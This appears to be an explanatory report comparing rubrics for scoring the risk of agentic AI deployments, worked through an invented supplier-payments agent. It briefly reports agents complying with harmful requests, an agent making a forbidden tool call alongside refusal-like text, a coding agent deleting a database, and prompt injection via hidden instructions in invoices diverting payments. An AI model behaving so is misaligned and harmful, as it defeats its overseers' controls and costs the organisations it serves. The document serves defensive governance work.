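# Risk-assessment rubrics for deploying agentic AI systems in organisations

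## What these rubrics assess and the words they use

A risk-assessment rubric for agentic AI is a fixed set of questions, each with described answer levels, that an organisation works through before it lets an AI system act inside its databases, mailboxes or bank accounts. Each property the rubric assesses, such as how sensitive the data is, is called a dimension. The answers combine into an overall risk class, called a tier, which determines which safeguards the use must have and who has to sign it off. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe, such as a spending cap or a trained reviewer. The risk that remains with the safeguards in place is called the residual risk, and a named person should accept it.

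Some organisations write their own rubric and others borrow one. Recent published instruments include the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), and the twelve-dimension rubric in Liu, Saxena and Asthana's *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). The publishers of all three expect to revise them. ARC scores each dimension 1, 2 or 3. These scores form an ordinal scale, meaning that a 3 is worse than a 2 but nobody has measured by how much. A rubric often feeds a gate, a point at which a project stops until specified evidence and approval are on file.

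### What counts as an agent

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two developers' definitions. OpenAI emphasises independence, defining agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Researchers use "agent" for programs that call a tool, programs that pursue an objective over many steps and programs that adapt over time, although each kind needs different tests.

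As a working definition, an agent, or agentic AI system, is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools such as databases, email or payment systems. It works in a loop of planning, acting, checking the result and adjusting. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* gives the example of an employee who hands an agent photographs of receipts from a business trip. Without following a sequence written in advance, the agent reads each photograph, extracts the amount and the vendor, picks a category and files the claim. If the company's system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may pause and ask whether to look up the expense policy.

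The World Economic Forum sets the same lower boundary. An agent is the right solution when people can state the goal and the constraints but cannot list the steps, while a workflow with every step scripted is ordinary automation. By this standard, a program that pays any invoice that matches its purchase order to the penny is automation, however much money it handles.

### An invented agent that pays suppliers

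In this hypothetical example, a manufacturer uses an agent in accounts payable, the office that pays its suppliers. The agent reads incoming invoices, matches each one to a purchase order and emails the supplier when the two differ. In version A, it also pays matched invoices of up to £5,000 without human review, while larger ones wait for the finance team. In version B, the agent does the same matching and emailing but can only draft payments, and a member of the finance team releases each one.

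If a chatbot tells a clerk to pay the wrong account, the clerk can check the answer and discard it. If version A makes the same mistake, the money has already gone, and the manufacturer has to ask a bank or the recipient to return it. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that chatbots often do harm when a person acts on their output, whereas agents can do harm directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that people have less chance to step in before an agent's failure causes damage.

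This is why so many of the rubrics' questions concern permissions. Authority is what an agent is permitted to do, such as read, write, send or pay. The World Economic Forum also counts the power to speak for the organisation and, where explicitly granted, to make binding commitments. Reversibility is how fully someone can undo an agent's action. Blast radius is how many people or systems one failure can reach. Versions A and B differ in one permission, which changes both reversibility and blast radius. The £5,000 limit helps less than it appears to because it applies to each payment, so forty wrong payments of £4,900 would total £196,000.

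Version B also carries risk because it still sends emails to outsiders. IMDA uses this as its example of an action that is hard to reverse, in contrast to a wrongly scheduled meeting, which the agent can reschedule. IMDA counts reversibility and write access towards impact, meaning how bad a failure would be, and autonomy and task complexity towards likelihood. Access to external systems counts towards both, since it exposes the agent to attack and lets its mistakes affect those systems.

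For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had its own model classify 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by its customers' agents in late 2025 and early 2026. Some 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved somehow, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. These figures are reassuring about the average call but are a poor guide to particular uses such as accounts payable, because nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where most edits can be rolled back, and all of them came through one provider.

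### Four things a rubric may rate

A rating can apply to the model, the agent, the deployment or the organisation. Vendors and buyers easily confuse these, and may treat a good score for one as if it covered another that has not been scored.

The model is the trained system that produces text and requests for action. The agent is that model plus its tools and its harness, meaning the instructions and controls around the model. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) treats safety as a property of a model working through a particular harness in a particular environment, so a model needs to be tested again when its harness changes. The best evidence for taking this view seriously is an experiment in *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), which held the model and the requests fixed and changed only the setting. The model refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% as an agent. *The Causal Impact of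 Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes cases in which an agent made a forbidden tool call alongside text that resembled a refusal, so a reviewer who read only the text would have passed them.

A joint testing exercise supports this, though its evidence is weaker. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), two models working as agents passed about 46% and 23% of safety tests on average. Their best results on any subset were around 60–70%, compared with roughly 99% in an earlier exercise with conversational tasks. However, the tasks differed between the two exercises, the testers ran each combination of language and model only once, and frequent technical failures made the agents' behaviour hard to judge. Still, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that agents are often more compliant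 with harmful requests. Refusal is only part of what matters for the payments agent, because an honest error over a bank account costs as much as a malicious one.

A deployment is one agent put to work in one workflow, with its own permissions, data and supervisors. In the payments example, the agent transfers £4,800 to a known supplier with no person involved. The same transfer is part of the agent's job in version A and a serious breach in version B. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) argues that an action does harm when it uses more authority than the user gave, and that the text in front of the model does not show how much that was. A rating of the agent in isolation cannot show how much authority the user gave either.

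Most of the instruments treat an assessment as covering only a particular deployment or configuration. The World Economic Forum calls for a separate authorisation profile for each deployment, so one agent used in three workflows may need three. It distinguishes this profile from model cards, system cards and agent cards, which are technical documents that describe what a system is and how it behaves, but not what a given company has allowed it to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes agent certificates that lapse when the tools or the environment change. Liu and colleagues tell users to reassess after any change in capabilities, tooling or context.

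Buyers usually can't rely on the vendor to have done this already. Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used agents and found agent-specific safety documents for only four. When a business builds its own agent on a vendor's platform, the vendor cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the model. The business therefore has to rate its own deployment with incomplete information about the underlying system.

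The last thing these rubrics assess is the organisation. Governance maturity is a graded rating of how established an organisation's rules, roles and checks for its agents are. A mature organisation is more likely to notice that someone has set a payment limit too high, but you cannot tell from its maturity score that version A's limit is too high today. Staufer and colleagues found that business platforms describe safety mainly in terms of compliance and data security. HubSpot lists several compliance certifications and a penetration test for Breeze, one of their case studies, but does not publish the test's method or results. Such certificates are evidence about a company's controls, but very little evidence that an agent pays the right supplier.

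Good ratings for individual deployments don't show that an organisation's overall risk is low. Ten deployments can each earn a good rating while all running on the same model, and the World Economic Forum warns that a single flaw in that model could spread across all of them at once. An organisation has to assess its deployments together to see this shared risk.

### Five levels of autonomy

Autonomy is how far an agent chooses and carries out its steps without a person directing it. It is easy to confuse with authority. Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs all day in the background with nobody watching. It has high autonomy but almost no authority. An agent with many powerful tools that keeps stopping for feedback is the opposite. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, so a developer can build the same model and tools to work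 at any of five levels, each named after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request and leaves the long-term planning to the user | Directs the whole workflow and approves any action the agent suggests |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user, taking some of the tasks | Edits the plan or the work, and takes over at any time |
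| 3 | Consultant | Leads the planning and the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Gives feedback, pauses the work and requests changes, perhaps with no means of taking over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve or an action that needs sign-off | Approves, rejects or supplies something missing, such as a password |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every decision and works around obstacles | Reads the logs and can press an emergency off-switch |

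Numbered levels are older than AI agents. Liu and colleagues trace them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remote undersea work, which Parasuraman and colleagues later refined. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) aligns its five levels with the same scale.

Assessors are most likely to disagree about the boundary between levels 3 and 4. Feng and colleagues illustrate it with the example of a written report. At level 3 the agent may ask the user what the report should contain, and at level 4 it has already chosen a format and asks for a yes or no. By that standard, version B of the payments agent is at level 4, since the finance team only releases what the agent has prepared. Version A is at level 4 for invoices above £5,000 and behaves like level 5 for the rest. IMDA's four-step adaptation of the scale uses approval before a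 payment as its example of a human and an agent collaborating, and approval only above a set amount as its example of a human approving. Version B is therefore a collaborator arrangement under IMDA's scale but an approver arrangement under Feng and colleagues' scale. A level is of little use unless the assessor also records which scale it came from and which actions a person actually reviews.

In the payments case, an approver-level rating does not guarantee that a human approves anything, because Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI system. Oversight in practice can also drift from the rated level. In Anthropic's usage data for its coding agent, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, so the increase partly reflected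 a change in how they supervised. Version B has no built-in equivalent to those interruptions. If a finance clerk releases two hundred drafts a day without opening them, version B operates much like version A but is still rated as B.

An agent's autonomy level is harder to measure than to assign. Feng and colleagues suggest running the agent on test tasks with no help, then adding more user involvement in each round until the agent reaches a set success rate. The amount of help it needs at that point determines its autonomy level. The result still depends partly on capability, since a weak agent that needs help will rate as less autonomous even if its developer built it to run alone.

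### What the rating decides

After an assessment, the organisation can approve the deployment as proposed, restrict it, escalate it to someone more senior or refuse it. IMDA reports that Dayos, a business automation company, gave an agent its internal IT tickets. Dayos scored each type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of tickets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection biweekly. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. Because Dayos rated each type of ticket separately, the same agent received an approval, a restriction and a refusal.

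The manufacturer could do the same. It might approve the invoice matching, restrict unattended payments to £500 and to suppliers it has paid before, and refuse any request to let the agent change a supplier's bank details. It might escalate the decision on the full £5,000 limit, perhaps to the finance director. Liu and colleagues suggest that deployments in their highest tier may need board approval. A refusal need not be permanent. Dayos intends to review its forbidden tickets as safeguards improve and are proven in real use.

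## Scoring one agent by its properties

The manufacturer's board might have to approve the payments agent, depending on the agent's tier. In ARC, the tier comes almost entirely from the twelve dimensions. Liu and colleagues wrote the framework at the Responsible AI Institute, a non-profit membership body, for agents that organisations build in-house. GovTech Singapore's *Agentic Risk Capability Framework* is a different framework with the same acronym.

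An ARC assessor first records the agent's name, type, industry and region, then ticks off six properties that show how far the system counts as an agent: a goal, perception, action, repeated cycles, adaptation to feedback and a stopping condition. The assessor then assigns the agent one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels and scores it 1, 2 or 3 on each dimension. Finally, the assessor completes a checklist of additional risk factors, such as handling personal data or processing financial transactions.

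Only the autonomy level and the twelve scores affect the tier. The additional factors affect which safeguards ARC recommends, so ticking "financial transaction processing" for the payments agent could add safeguards but would not change its tier.

### The payments agent's twelve scores

The middle column gives the property that earns each score, from 1 to 3.

| Dimension | What earns 1; 2; 3 | Version A | Version B |
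|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action; a person can intervene; nobody oversees it in real time | 2 | 1 |
| Decision scope | One task; one business function; the whole enterprise | 2 | 2 |
| Temporal coupling | Separate actions; chained steps; continuous feedback loops | 2 | 2 |
| Action authority | Reads or advises; creates or changes content; executes transactions | 3 | 2 |
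| System reach | One internal system; several internal systems; third-party or cross-domain systems | 3 | 2 |
| Blast radius | One user; a team or department; the enterprise or the public | 2 | 2 |
| Persistence | No memory; memory within a session; long-term memory | 2 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Full; partial; none, or effects that cascade | 2 | 1 |
| Control authority | Works alone; supervises other agents; runs fleets of agents | 1 | 1 |
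| Data sensitivity | Public; internal or confidential; regulated or most valuable | 2 | 2 |
| Aggregation risk | None; limited; combines data across sessions or infers new facts | 2 | 2 |
| Data egress | Constrained outputs; several controlled outputs; external or multi-tool paths | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **25** | **21** |
| **Average** | | **2.08** | **1.75** |
| **Tier** | | **3** | **2** |

Version A scores 3 on action authority because it makes payments, and 3 on system reach because those payments go through a bank. It scores 2 on autonomy, assuming someone in finance watches the payments go out and can stop them. Otherwise, it scores 3. It scores 2 on reversibility because the bank or the recipient may return the money.

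Version B scores lower on four dimensions because a person releases each payment and the agent does not interact with the bank. Those scores are based only on the payment, but version B also emails suppliers without review. An assessor who counted the emails would raise autonomy and reversibility to 2, for a total of 23 and an average of 1.92, which would leave the tier unchanged. The tier would rise to 3 if the assessor also counted the suppliers' mail systems as third-party systems, or if the agent could email any address, since the 2 for data egress assumes that it can only use addresses on file.

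### How the scores become a tier

Liu and colleagues state the rule in terms of both the highest score and the average:

- **Tier 1 (low):** every dimension scores 1 and the average is below 1.5.
- **Tier 2 (medium):** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- **Tier 3 (high):** any dimension scores 3, or the agent is at autonomy level 5.

If a dimension doesn't apply to a type of agent, the assessor leaves it out and averages the rest.

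The average never changes the tier. Any score above 1 already puts the agent in Tier 2 or Tier 3, and if every dimension scores 1, the average is 1.0, so requiring an average below 1.5 excludes no further agents. Liu and colleagues keep the average because they think it helps separate low risk from medium, but it can't do that under their own rule. It does give a rough idea of how widely the risk is spread across the dimensions.

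Twelve dimensions with three levels each allow 531,441 sets of scores. Leaving the autonomy level aside, exactly one set gives Tier 1, 4,095 give Tier 2, and 527,345, or 99.2%, give Tier 3. The lower tiers are therefore narrow, although these shares don't predict how real agents will be distributed, because real scores are not random. Version B could reach Tier 1 only if it kept no memory, worked in one system and handled nothing confidential, which is hard to imagine for an agent that reads invoices.

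An agent's autonomy level can override its dimension scores. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, levels 3 and 4 as medium and level 5 as high. A level 5 agent goes into Tier 3 even if none of its dimensions scores 3, which could happen when a person watches the agent and can switch it off. Levels 3 and 4 lift an agent to Tier 2 when its scores are "borderline" between low and medium. Since a single 2 already puts an agent in at least Tier 2, this rule could only affect an agent that scores 1 on all twelve dimensions.

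The override can also conflict with the autonomy score. Version B is at level 4 and therefore medium risk, but it scores 1 for autonomy in the table because of its approval step. Its other scores keep it in Tier 2 anyway. An assessor who recorded version A at level 5 because its small payments are unreviewed would place it in Tier 3 for that reason alone.

Under ARC, Tier 1 agents get documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. Tier 2 adds measures such as limits on the model's behaviour, a kill switch and closer monitoring. Tier 3 brings third-party validation, continuous monitoring, reporting to regulators and possibly board approval. The manufacturer can therefore avoid the cost of outside validation by choosing version B, but must then pay people to release the payments.

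When several agents work together, the whole system takes the tier of its highest-rated member. Suppose the manufacturer split version A into one agent that reads invoices, one that matches them and one that pays them. The first two might each be Tier 2, but the paying agent would be Tier 3, so the whole system would be Tier 3. The rule stops a developer from lowering a system's tier by dividing up the work. Liu and colleagues justify it by arguing that a high-risk agent can pass its effects on to the others.

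### Seven illustrative profiles

Liu and colleagues scored one typical configuration for each of seven agent types. They did not assess real systems, so the profiles are best read as a check on whether the rubric produces sensible scores.

| Type of agent | Autonomy level | Total | Average | Dimensions scored 3 | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 5 | 28 | 2.33 | Autonomy, temporal coupling, persistence, data sensitivity | 3 |
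| Tool-using | 3 | 25 | 2.08 | System reach, data egress | 3 |
| Embedded or physical | 5 | 23 | 1.92 | Autonomy, action authority, blast radius, reversibility | 3 |
| Decision support | 1–2 | 17 | 1.42 | Data sensitivity | 3 |
| Transaction | 3 | 15 | 1.25 | None | 2 |
| Knowledge assistant | 1–2 | 14 | 1.17 | None | 2 |
| Coding assistant (autocomplete) | 1 | 14 | 1.17 | None | 2 |

Four of the seven are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1. The coding assistant only suggests code, and a developer has to accept each suggestion. The rule puts it in Tier 2 because its session memory and its access to confidential code each score 2, although Liu and colleagues expect this kind of tool to be Tier 1 elsewhere in the paper.

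The transaction agent is a more serious problem for anyone rating a payments agent. Liu and colleagues describe this type as executing purchases, payments and claims, and their rubric assigns a 3 for the authority to execute transactions. But in their profile they give it a 1, the score for an agent that only reads or advises. They also give it a 2 for persistence, although it keeps transaction history across sessions, which the rubric scores as 3. Correcting either score would move the profile to Tier 3. Liu and colleagues say that Tier 2 is arguably the lowest defensible tier for a customer-facing transaction agent and that additions would easily raise it. Still, a manufacturer that copied the profile instead of applying the rubric would put version A one tier too low.

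Saxena, one of the framework's creators, gives a reason to expect the higher tier. *Agentic AI Governance Lessons from Financial Services* reports a pattern from Saxena's conversations with banks and payment networks. Payments agents began by flagging anomalies and waiting for a person to act. The institutions then relaxed the confirmations because the system was reliable, raised the autonomy thresholds and connected new systems. Each change was reasonable, but together they produced an agent with high-risk authority under rules written for a cautious pilot eighteen months earlier. Saxena names no institution and gives no counts, so the account doesn't show how common the pattern is.

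Saxena's remedy is to apply ARC's rule of reassessing an agent after material changes. The Responsible AI Institute's *Why Is Agent Risk Classification So Important?* adds that an organisation should decide in advance what counts as a material change, before anyone is under pressure to argue that nothing material has changed. For the manufacturer, raising the limit from £5,000 to £10,000 would be an obvious candidate. But a new assessment might give the same twelve scores, because no dimension includes an amount of money.

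Better evidence may come from the Responsible AI Institute's *TrustX for Finance* (2026), a programme launched in June to apply the twelve-dimension model to agents that can initiate payments. U.S. Bank and NatWest are founding members and are contributing live uses. The Institute has committed to keeping the scoring logic public, so outsiders should be able to check whether the transaction profile works for those uses.

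### The argument for a strict rule

Liu and colleagues anticipate the objection that their rule is too restrictive. They give the example of ambient voice technology, which listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. They say this software, which Britain's National Health Service (NHS) introduced despite its high-risk features, now greatly improves clinical efficiency. A rule that puts every such tool in the top tier might discourage people from building new ones.

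Their main reply is that no number of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk one, as they could in an average. An agent that could execute transactions but scored 1 on the other eleven dimensions would average 1.17, well inside the low range. Their decision-support profile averages 1.42 even though it includes handling regulated data. The argument is convincing here, because an agent's lack of long-term memory does not help recover a wrong payment.

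But the argument only shows that a 3 should remain visible, not that every 3 calls for the same response. Under ARC, a tool that reads regulated records and advises a doctor falls in the same tier as a self-driving car, though the two may need quite different safeguards. An organisation can't tell from the tier alone which of them needs its board's attention.

Partial improvements also don't lower the tier under this rule. Limiting version A to £500 payments to known suppliers, as suggested earlier, would greatly cut the likely loss. But the agent would still execute transactions through a bank, so two dimensions would stay at 3 and the tier would not change. A team that wants a lower tier has to reduce every score of 3. Some teams will redesign the agent, as in version B, and others may be tempted to score it more leniently.

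Liu and colleagues also argue that strictness helps innovation in the long run. They say that early warnings let developers build in guardrails, and that products that ignore governance will not survive once binding laws arrive. This is plausible, but they offer no data, and the NHS example supports the objection better than the reply. The maximum is a sound way to decide which agents need a closer look, but a poor way to rank the many agents it selects.

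### Multiplying the scores instead

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Capabilities-Based Risk Assessment (CBRA) for AI Systems* (2025) combines scores by multiplication. The Alliance is an industry body for cloud security, and it wrote CBRA largely with purchased AI services in mind. The formula is:

Risk = criticality × autonomy × permission × impact

Criticality is how much the organisation depends on the system. Permission covers what the system can read, write and execute, and impact is the worst plausible harm from one failure. Each element is scored from 1 to 3, so the product ranges from 1 to 81.

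The Alliance tells assessors to raise criticality for systems that control payments, so both versions of the payments agent can reasonably score 3 for criticality. Version A takes bounded actions (autonomy 2), writes to a live payment system (permission 3) and could cause a moderate loss (impact 2), so its four scores multiply to 36. If the finance team releases every payment, autonomy falls to 1 and permission to 2, and version B scores 12. The product falls by two thirds, whereas the ARC average fell by about a sixth. With the £500 limit, version A's impact might drop to 1, which would halve its score to 18.

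This sensitivity is the main attraction. *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) argues that small improvements to permissions or to limits on autonomy can reduce the total substantially, so the score also serves as a plan for reducing risk. ARC uses the maximum rating, so its score does not fall until no 3s remain.

The drawback is that a low score on one element offsets high scores on the others, which Liu and colleagues set out to prevent. An agent with 3 for criticality, permission and impact but 1 for autonomy scores 27, below version A's 36, even though its failure could be far worse. That ranking is right only if the person reviewing the agent's recommendations really reads them. The Alliance partly deals with this by telling assessors to keep the four separate scores, because two systems with the same total can have very different risks.

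Multiplication also assumes that a 2 is twice as bad as a 1, which an ordinal scale doesn't establish. Consider an agent with one high score and three low ones (3 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 3) and another with two medium scores and two low ones (2 × 2 × 1 × 1 = 4). The second agent ranks as riskier. But an organisation could just as well number the levels 1, 2 and 5, which would make the products 5 and 4 and reverse the ranking. Averages have the same problem, but taking the maximum score avoids it because the maximum depends only on the order of the levels.

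CBRA's published arithmetic is also inconsistent. The text describes a five-point scale, but the scoring key has three points. Its high-risk example is an agent that can change who has access to live systems. The example's scores of 3, 2, 3 and 3 multiply to 54, but the Alliance prints 48 in both documents. No four scores on a three-point scale multiply to 48, although scores on a five-point scale could.

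The Alliance defines its low, medium and high levels by the consequences of failure, without numerical boundaries. Low-risk systems get baseline controls from its catalogue of more than 240, while high-risk systems need nearly the whole catalogue. Version A looks much like one of its medium-risk examples, an agent that negotiates with suppliers and places orders for a retailer. Mistakes there cost money, but managers can correct course. So the same agent is high-risk in ARC, because of what it can do, and probably medium-risk in CBRA, because the company would survive its mistakes.

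### Scoring a flaw in the agent

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a scoring system for agents called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 in March. AIVSS rates one vulnerability at a time and does not rate the agent as a whole. It starts from the flaw's score on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10 for ordinary software, and adds an uplift for the agent's properties:

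Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The ten factors, each scored 0, 0.5 or 1, are autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents and self-modification. The threat multiplier is 1.00 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has demonstrated an attack and 0.50 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1.00 for weak or absent safeguards, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones that the organisation has validated.

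Suppose an attacker can divert a payment by hiding an instruction in an invoice, and this flaw has a CVSS score of 6.0. Version A might score 1 each for autonomy and natural-language control, 0.5 each for tools, context, unpredictability, opacity and memory, and 0 for the rest, for a total of 4.5. With a demonstrated attack and no safeguards, the uplift is 4 × 0.45 × 0.97 = 1.75 and the final score is 7.7. That moves the flaw from OWASP's medium band (4.0 to 6.9) to its high band (7.0 to 8.9).

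Version B acts alone only when it sends emails, so its autonomy factor might be 0.5. With the same CVSS score, its overall score is 7.6. The approval step lowers the score by only a tenth of a point because autonomy is one of ten equally weighted factors, whereas in ARC it separated the two versions by a whole tier. In practice, an assessor might also lower version B's CVSS score, since the attack could no longer move money by itself.

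The uplift matters most for flaws that look minor. In one of OWASP's ten worked examples, an attacker gradually shifts the goal of a long-running assistant. The flaw scores only 2.1 on CVSS, but the ten factors add up to 6.5, which raises the final score to 7.1. OWASP concludes that in such a case the organisation should restrict the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, because fixing the flaw alone would do little. All ten examples assume no effective safeguards. Seven score as critical and three as high, so none falls at the bottom of the scale, and the same is true of ARC's profiles.

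Unlike ARC, AIVSS gives explicit credit for safeguards. If the manufacturer had a proven block on payments to any account not already on the supplier's record, version A's score would fall from 7.7 to 5.2. OWASP set the lowest mitigation factor at 0.67 because it judged that no safeguard removes all of an agent's risk, and it calls the number provisional. With strong safeguards, even a flaw with the maximum score of 10 falls to 6.7, which is medium. The score therefore depends heavily on whoever decides that a safeguard is strong, and OWASP's default is to assume that it isn't until someone has shown that it works.

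OWASP warns that its scores are ordinal, so users should not average them and should treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equivalent, since both are critical. The warning is sensible, but it applies equally to the ratings behind each score. The formula adds up ten ratings of 0, 0.5 or 1, which assumes that half a point of opacity is the same amount of risk as half a point of autonomy, although nobody has measured whether it is.

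AIVSS can also score only vulnerabilities. If version A pays the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names, the cause may be a bad match, with no attacker or security flaw involved. OWASP leaves it to a committee of security, privacy and engineering staff to rate the whole agent high, moderate or low, using the AIVSS scores and their own judgement.

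## Listing an agent's risks from its capabilities

The manufacturer learns from a tier how strictly to control the payments agent, but not which failures to guard against. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) presents a way to identify those failures, the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, developed at Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech. The assessor declares what the agent can do, then looks up the risks that follow in a risk register, a standing list of things that can go wrong, with suggested safeguards for each. The framework does not produce an overall score.

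### From capabilities to safeguards

The assessment has six steps:

1. Declare the agent's components, design and capabilities.
2. Take from the register every risk attached to them.
3. Rate the impact and likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5.
4. Keep the risks that reach the organisation's minimum on both ratings.
5. Apply the safeguards that the register links to those risks.
6. Judge whether the residual risk is acceptable.

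GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* lists 46 risks and 88 safeguards. Eighteen of the risks enter every assessment because they come from the components and design that every agent has. The components are the model, its instructions, its tools and its memory. Design covers how agents connect to one another, what each may access, and how well people can monitor and trace what they do. The other 28 risks depend on which of 13 capabilities the agent has, such as searching the web, running code or carrying out business transactions.

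Khoo and colleagues assess capabilities rather than individual tools because several tools can do the same job and one tool can do several. A list of safeguards for every search service on the market would be long and soon out of date. GovTech Singapore's *For AI Developers* treats a group of agents as having every capability that any one of them has, so the manufacturer could not shorten its list by splitting the payments agent into three.

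Each entry in the register combines one of these elements with a way of failing and a resulting harm. The agent may make a mistake, an outsider may manipulate it, or one of its tools may malfunction. For example, an agent that manages data may flood a database with repeated queries and cause an outage. Khoo and colleagues suggest listing only risks that research or a real case supports. This keeps out speculation, but the register will usually lag behind new kinds of failure.

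GovTech Singapore's *Controls for agentic systems* defines three levels of obligation for the safeguards. An organisation must adopt Level 0 safeguards as written, may adapt Level 1 safeguards, and should consider Level 2 safeguards, especially for high-risk systems. If a risk has no known safeguard, the team has to decide whether it can accept the risk.

Residual risk is harder to judge because it depends on the particular system. A filter trained on past attacks may miss a new one, or someone may configure the agent wrongly. Two capabilities can also be more dangerous together than apart. An agent that can only read a stranger's invoice can do little harm, but one that can also make payments may act on the invoice's contents. The register lists risks one capability at a time, so the assessor has to spot most of these combinations.

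### Two worked cases

Khoo and colleagues apply the steps to two hypothetical agents. The first researches a question on the web and writes a report. The second builds web apps from descriptions given by people with no technical training. It writes the code, runs it and puts the app in a test environment.

| | Research agent | App-building agent |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable risks | 38 | 48 |
| Minimum impact to keep a risk | 3 | 3 |
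| Minimum likelihood to keep a risk | 4 | 3 |
| Risks kept | 10 | 25 |
| Safeguards | 17 | Many more, but no figure given |

One risk for the research agent is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, in this case a web page. This risk gets 4 for impact because the damage can spread beyond the system and hurt the company's reputation. It gets 5 for likelihood because attackers have done it in practice and need no access to the system. For the app builder, deleting a database gets only 3 for impact because the app is not yet in live use. It gets 4 for likelihood because another coding agent has already done it.

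Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference between 10 and 25 arises because the second company keeps risks that the first would discard as too unlikely. The two numbers therefore don't measure how much riskier the app builder is. A company can shorten its list by raising the minimum for keeping a risk, without making the agent any safer.

The research agent's individual ratings, listed in an appendix, show nine risks kept, not ten. Lowering the minimum likelihood to 3 still gives nine, because the only risk with a likelihood of exactly 3, repeating personal information, has an impact of 2, which is too low to keep it. With the same minimums, the comparison is therefore 9 against 25, so the companies' different levels of caution do not explain the gap. Without the app builder's ratings, it is impossible to tell how many of its 25 risks would meet a minimum likelihood of 4.

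The totals are unreliable. The app builder's total is 48 applicable risks, but the register lists only 46. Following the steps with the published register gives 28 for the research agent and 37 for the app builder. The most likely explanation is that the totals come from an older, longer register, since the ten kept risks include two risk numbers that are missing from the current one. Khoo and colleagues repeat the totals in the 2026 conference version. The app builder probably does carry more risk than the research agent, because it has all three of that agent's capabilities and four more.

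The 17 safeguards match the nine risks in the appendix, and ten of the safeguards are Level 0. But some don't suit the agent. One limits computer use to trusted resources, although this agent does not operate a computer. Many links in the printed register also seem to be off by one row. For example, methods for reducing false statements appear beside the risk of leaking personal information, one row above the risk they fit. A team that followed the links without checking them could adopt the wrong safeguards even if its paperwork was complete.

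The case also shows that Level 0 safeguards can be lost when a team drops the risks they address. The research team rates vague instructions 1 for both impact and likelihood and drops that risk, along with its Level 0 safeguard, a clear statement of the agent's role and limits. GovTech Singapore's *About the ARC Framework* describes an earlier version of the framework, which had a short list of baseline safeguards that an organisation could enforce for every system. That seems a better way to handle measures that nobody should skip.

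### Four of the payments agent's risks

Version A of the payments agent plans its work, chooses between tools, writes text, emails suppliers on the company's behalf, makes payments, connects to other software and manages files. With those capabilities, 36 of the 46 risks apply. Version B can do everything except make payments, and 34 risks apply. The totals barely differ, even though the two risks that no longer apply are among the most serious.

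The ratings below are illustrative, with impact first and likelihood second.

| Risk | Version A | Version B | Kept if minimum likelihood is 4 | Kept if minimum likelihood is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction in an invoice diverts a payment | 4, 5 | 3, 5 | A and B | A and B |
| The model confuses two suppliers with similar names | 3, 4 | 2, 4 | A | A |
| The agent makes a payment outside its authorised limits | 4, 3 | Does not apply | Neither | A |
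| An attacker obtains the agent's payment credentials | 5, 2 | Does not apply | Neither | Neither |

In version A, the hidden instruction gets the same ratings as the malicious web page, because anyone can send the company an invoice. Because of the slipped rows, the safeguards printed beside this risk in the register are favouring reputable search results and logging the health of the system, neither of which would stop a forged invoice. Two Level 0 safeguards listed elsewhere fit much better: screening inputs for injected instructions, and rejecting unknown files until someone has scanned them. A well-worded invoice might still get through, so the manufacturer would also want to block payments to accounts that are not on the supplier's record.

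The register covers the confusion between suppliers, which OWASP's vulnerability score does not, and lists it under an insufficiently reliable model. At Level 0, the manufacturer must compare several models before deployment and log all inputs and outputs. At Level 1, a person should approve high-impact actions. The manufacturer could adapt this to require approval only for the first payment to each supplier.

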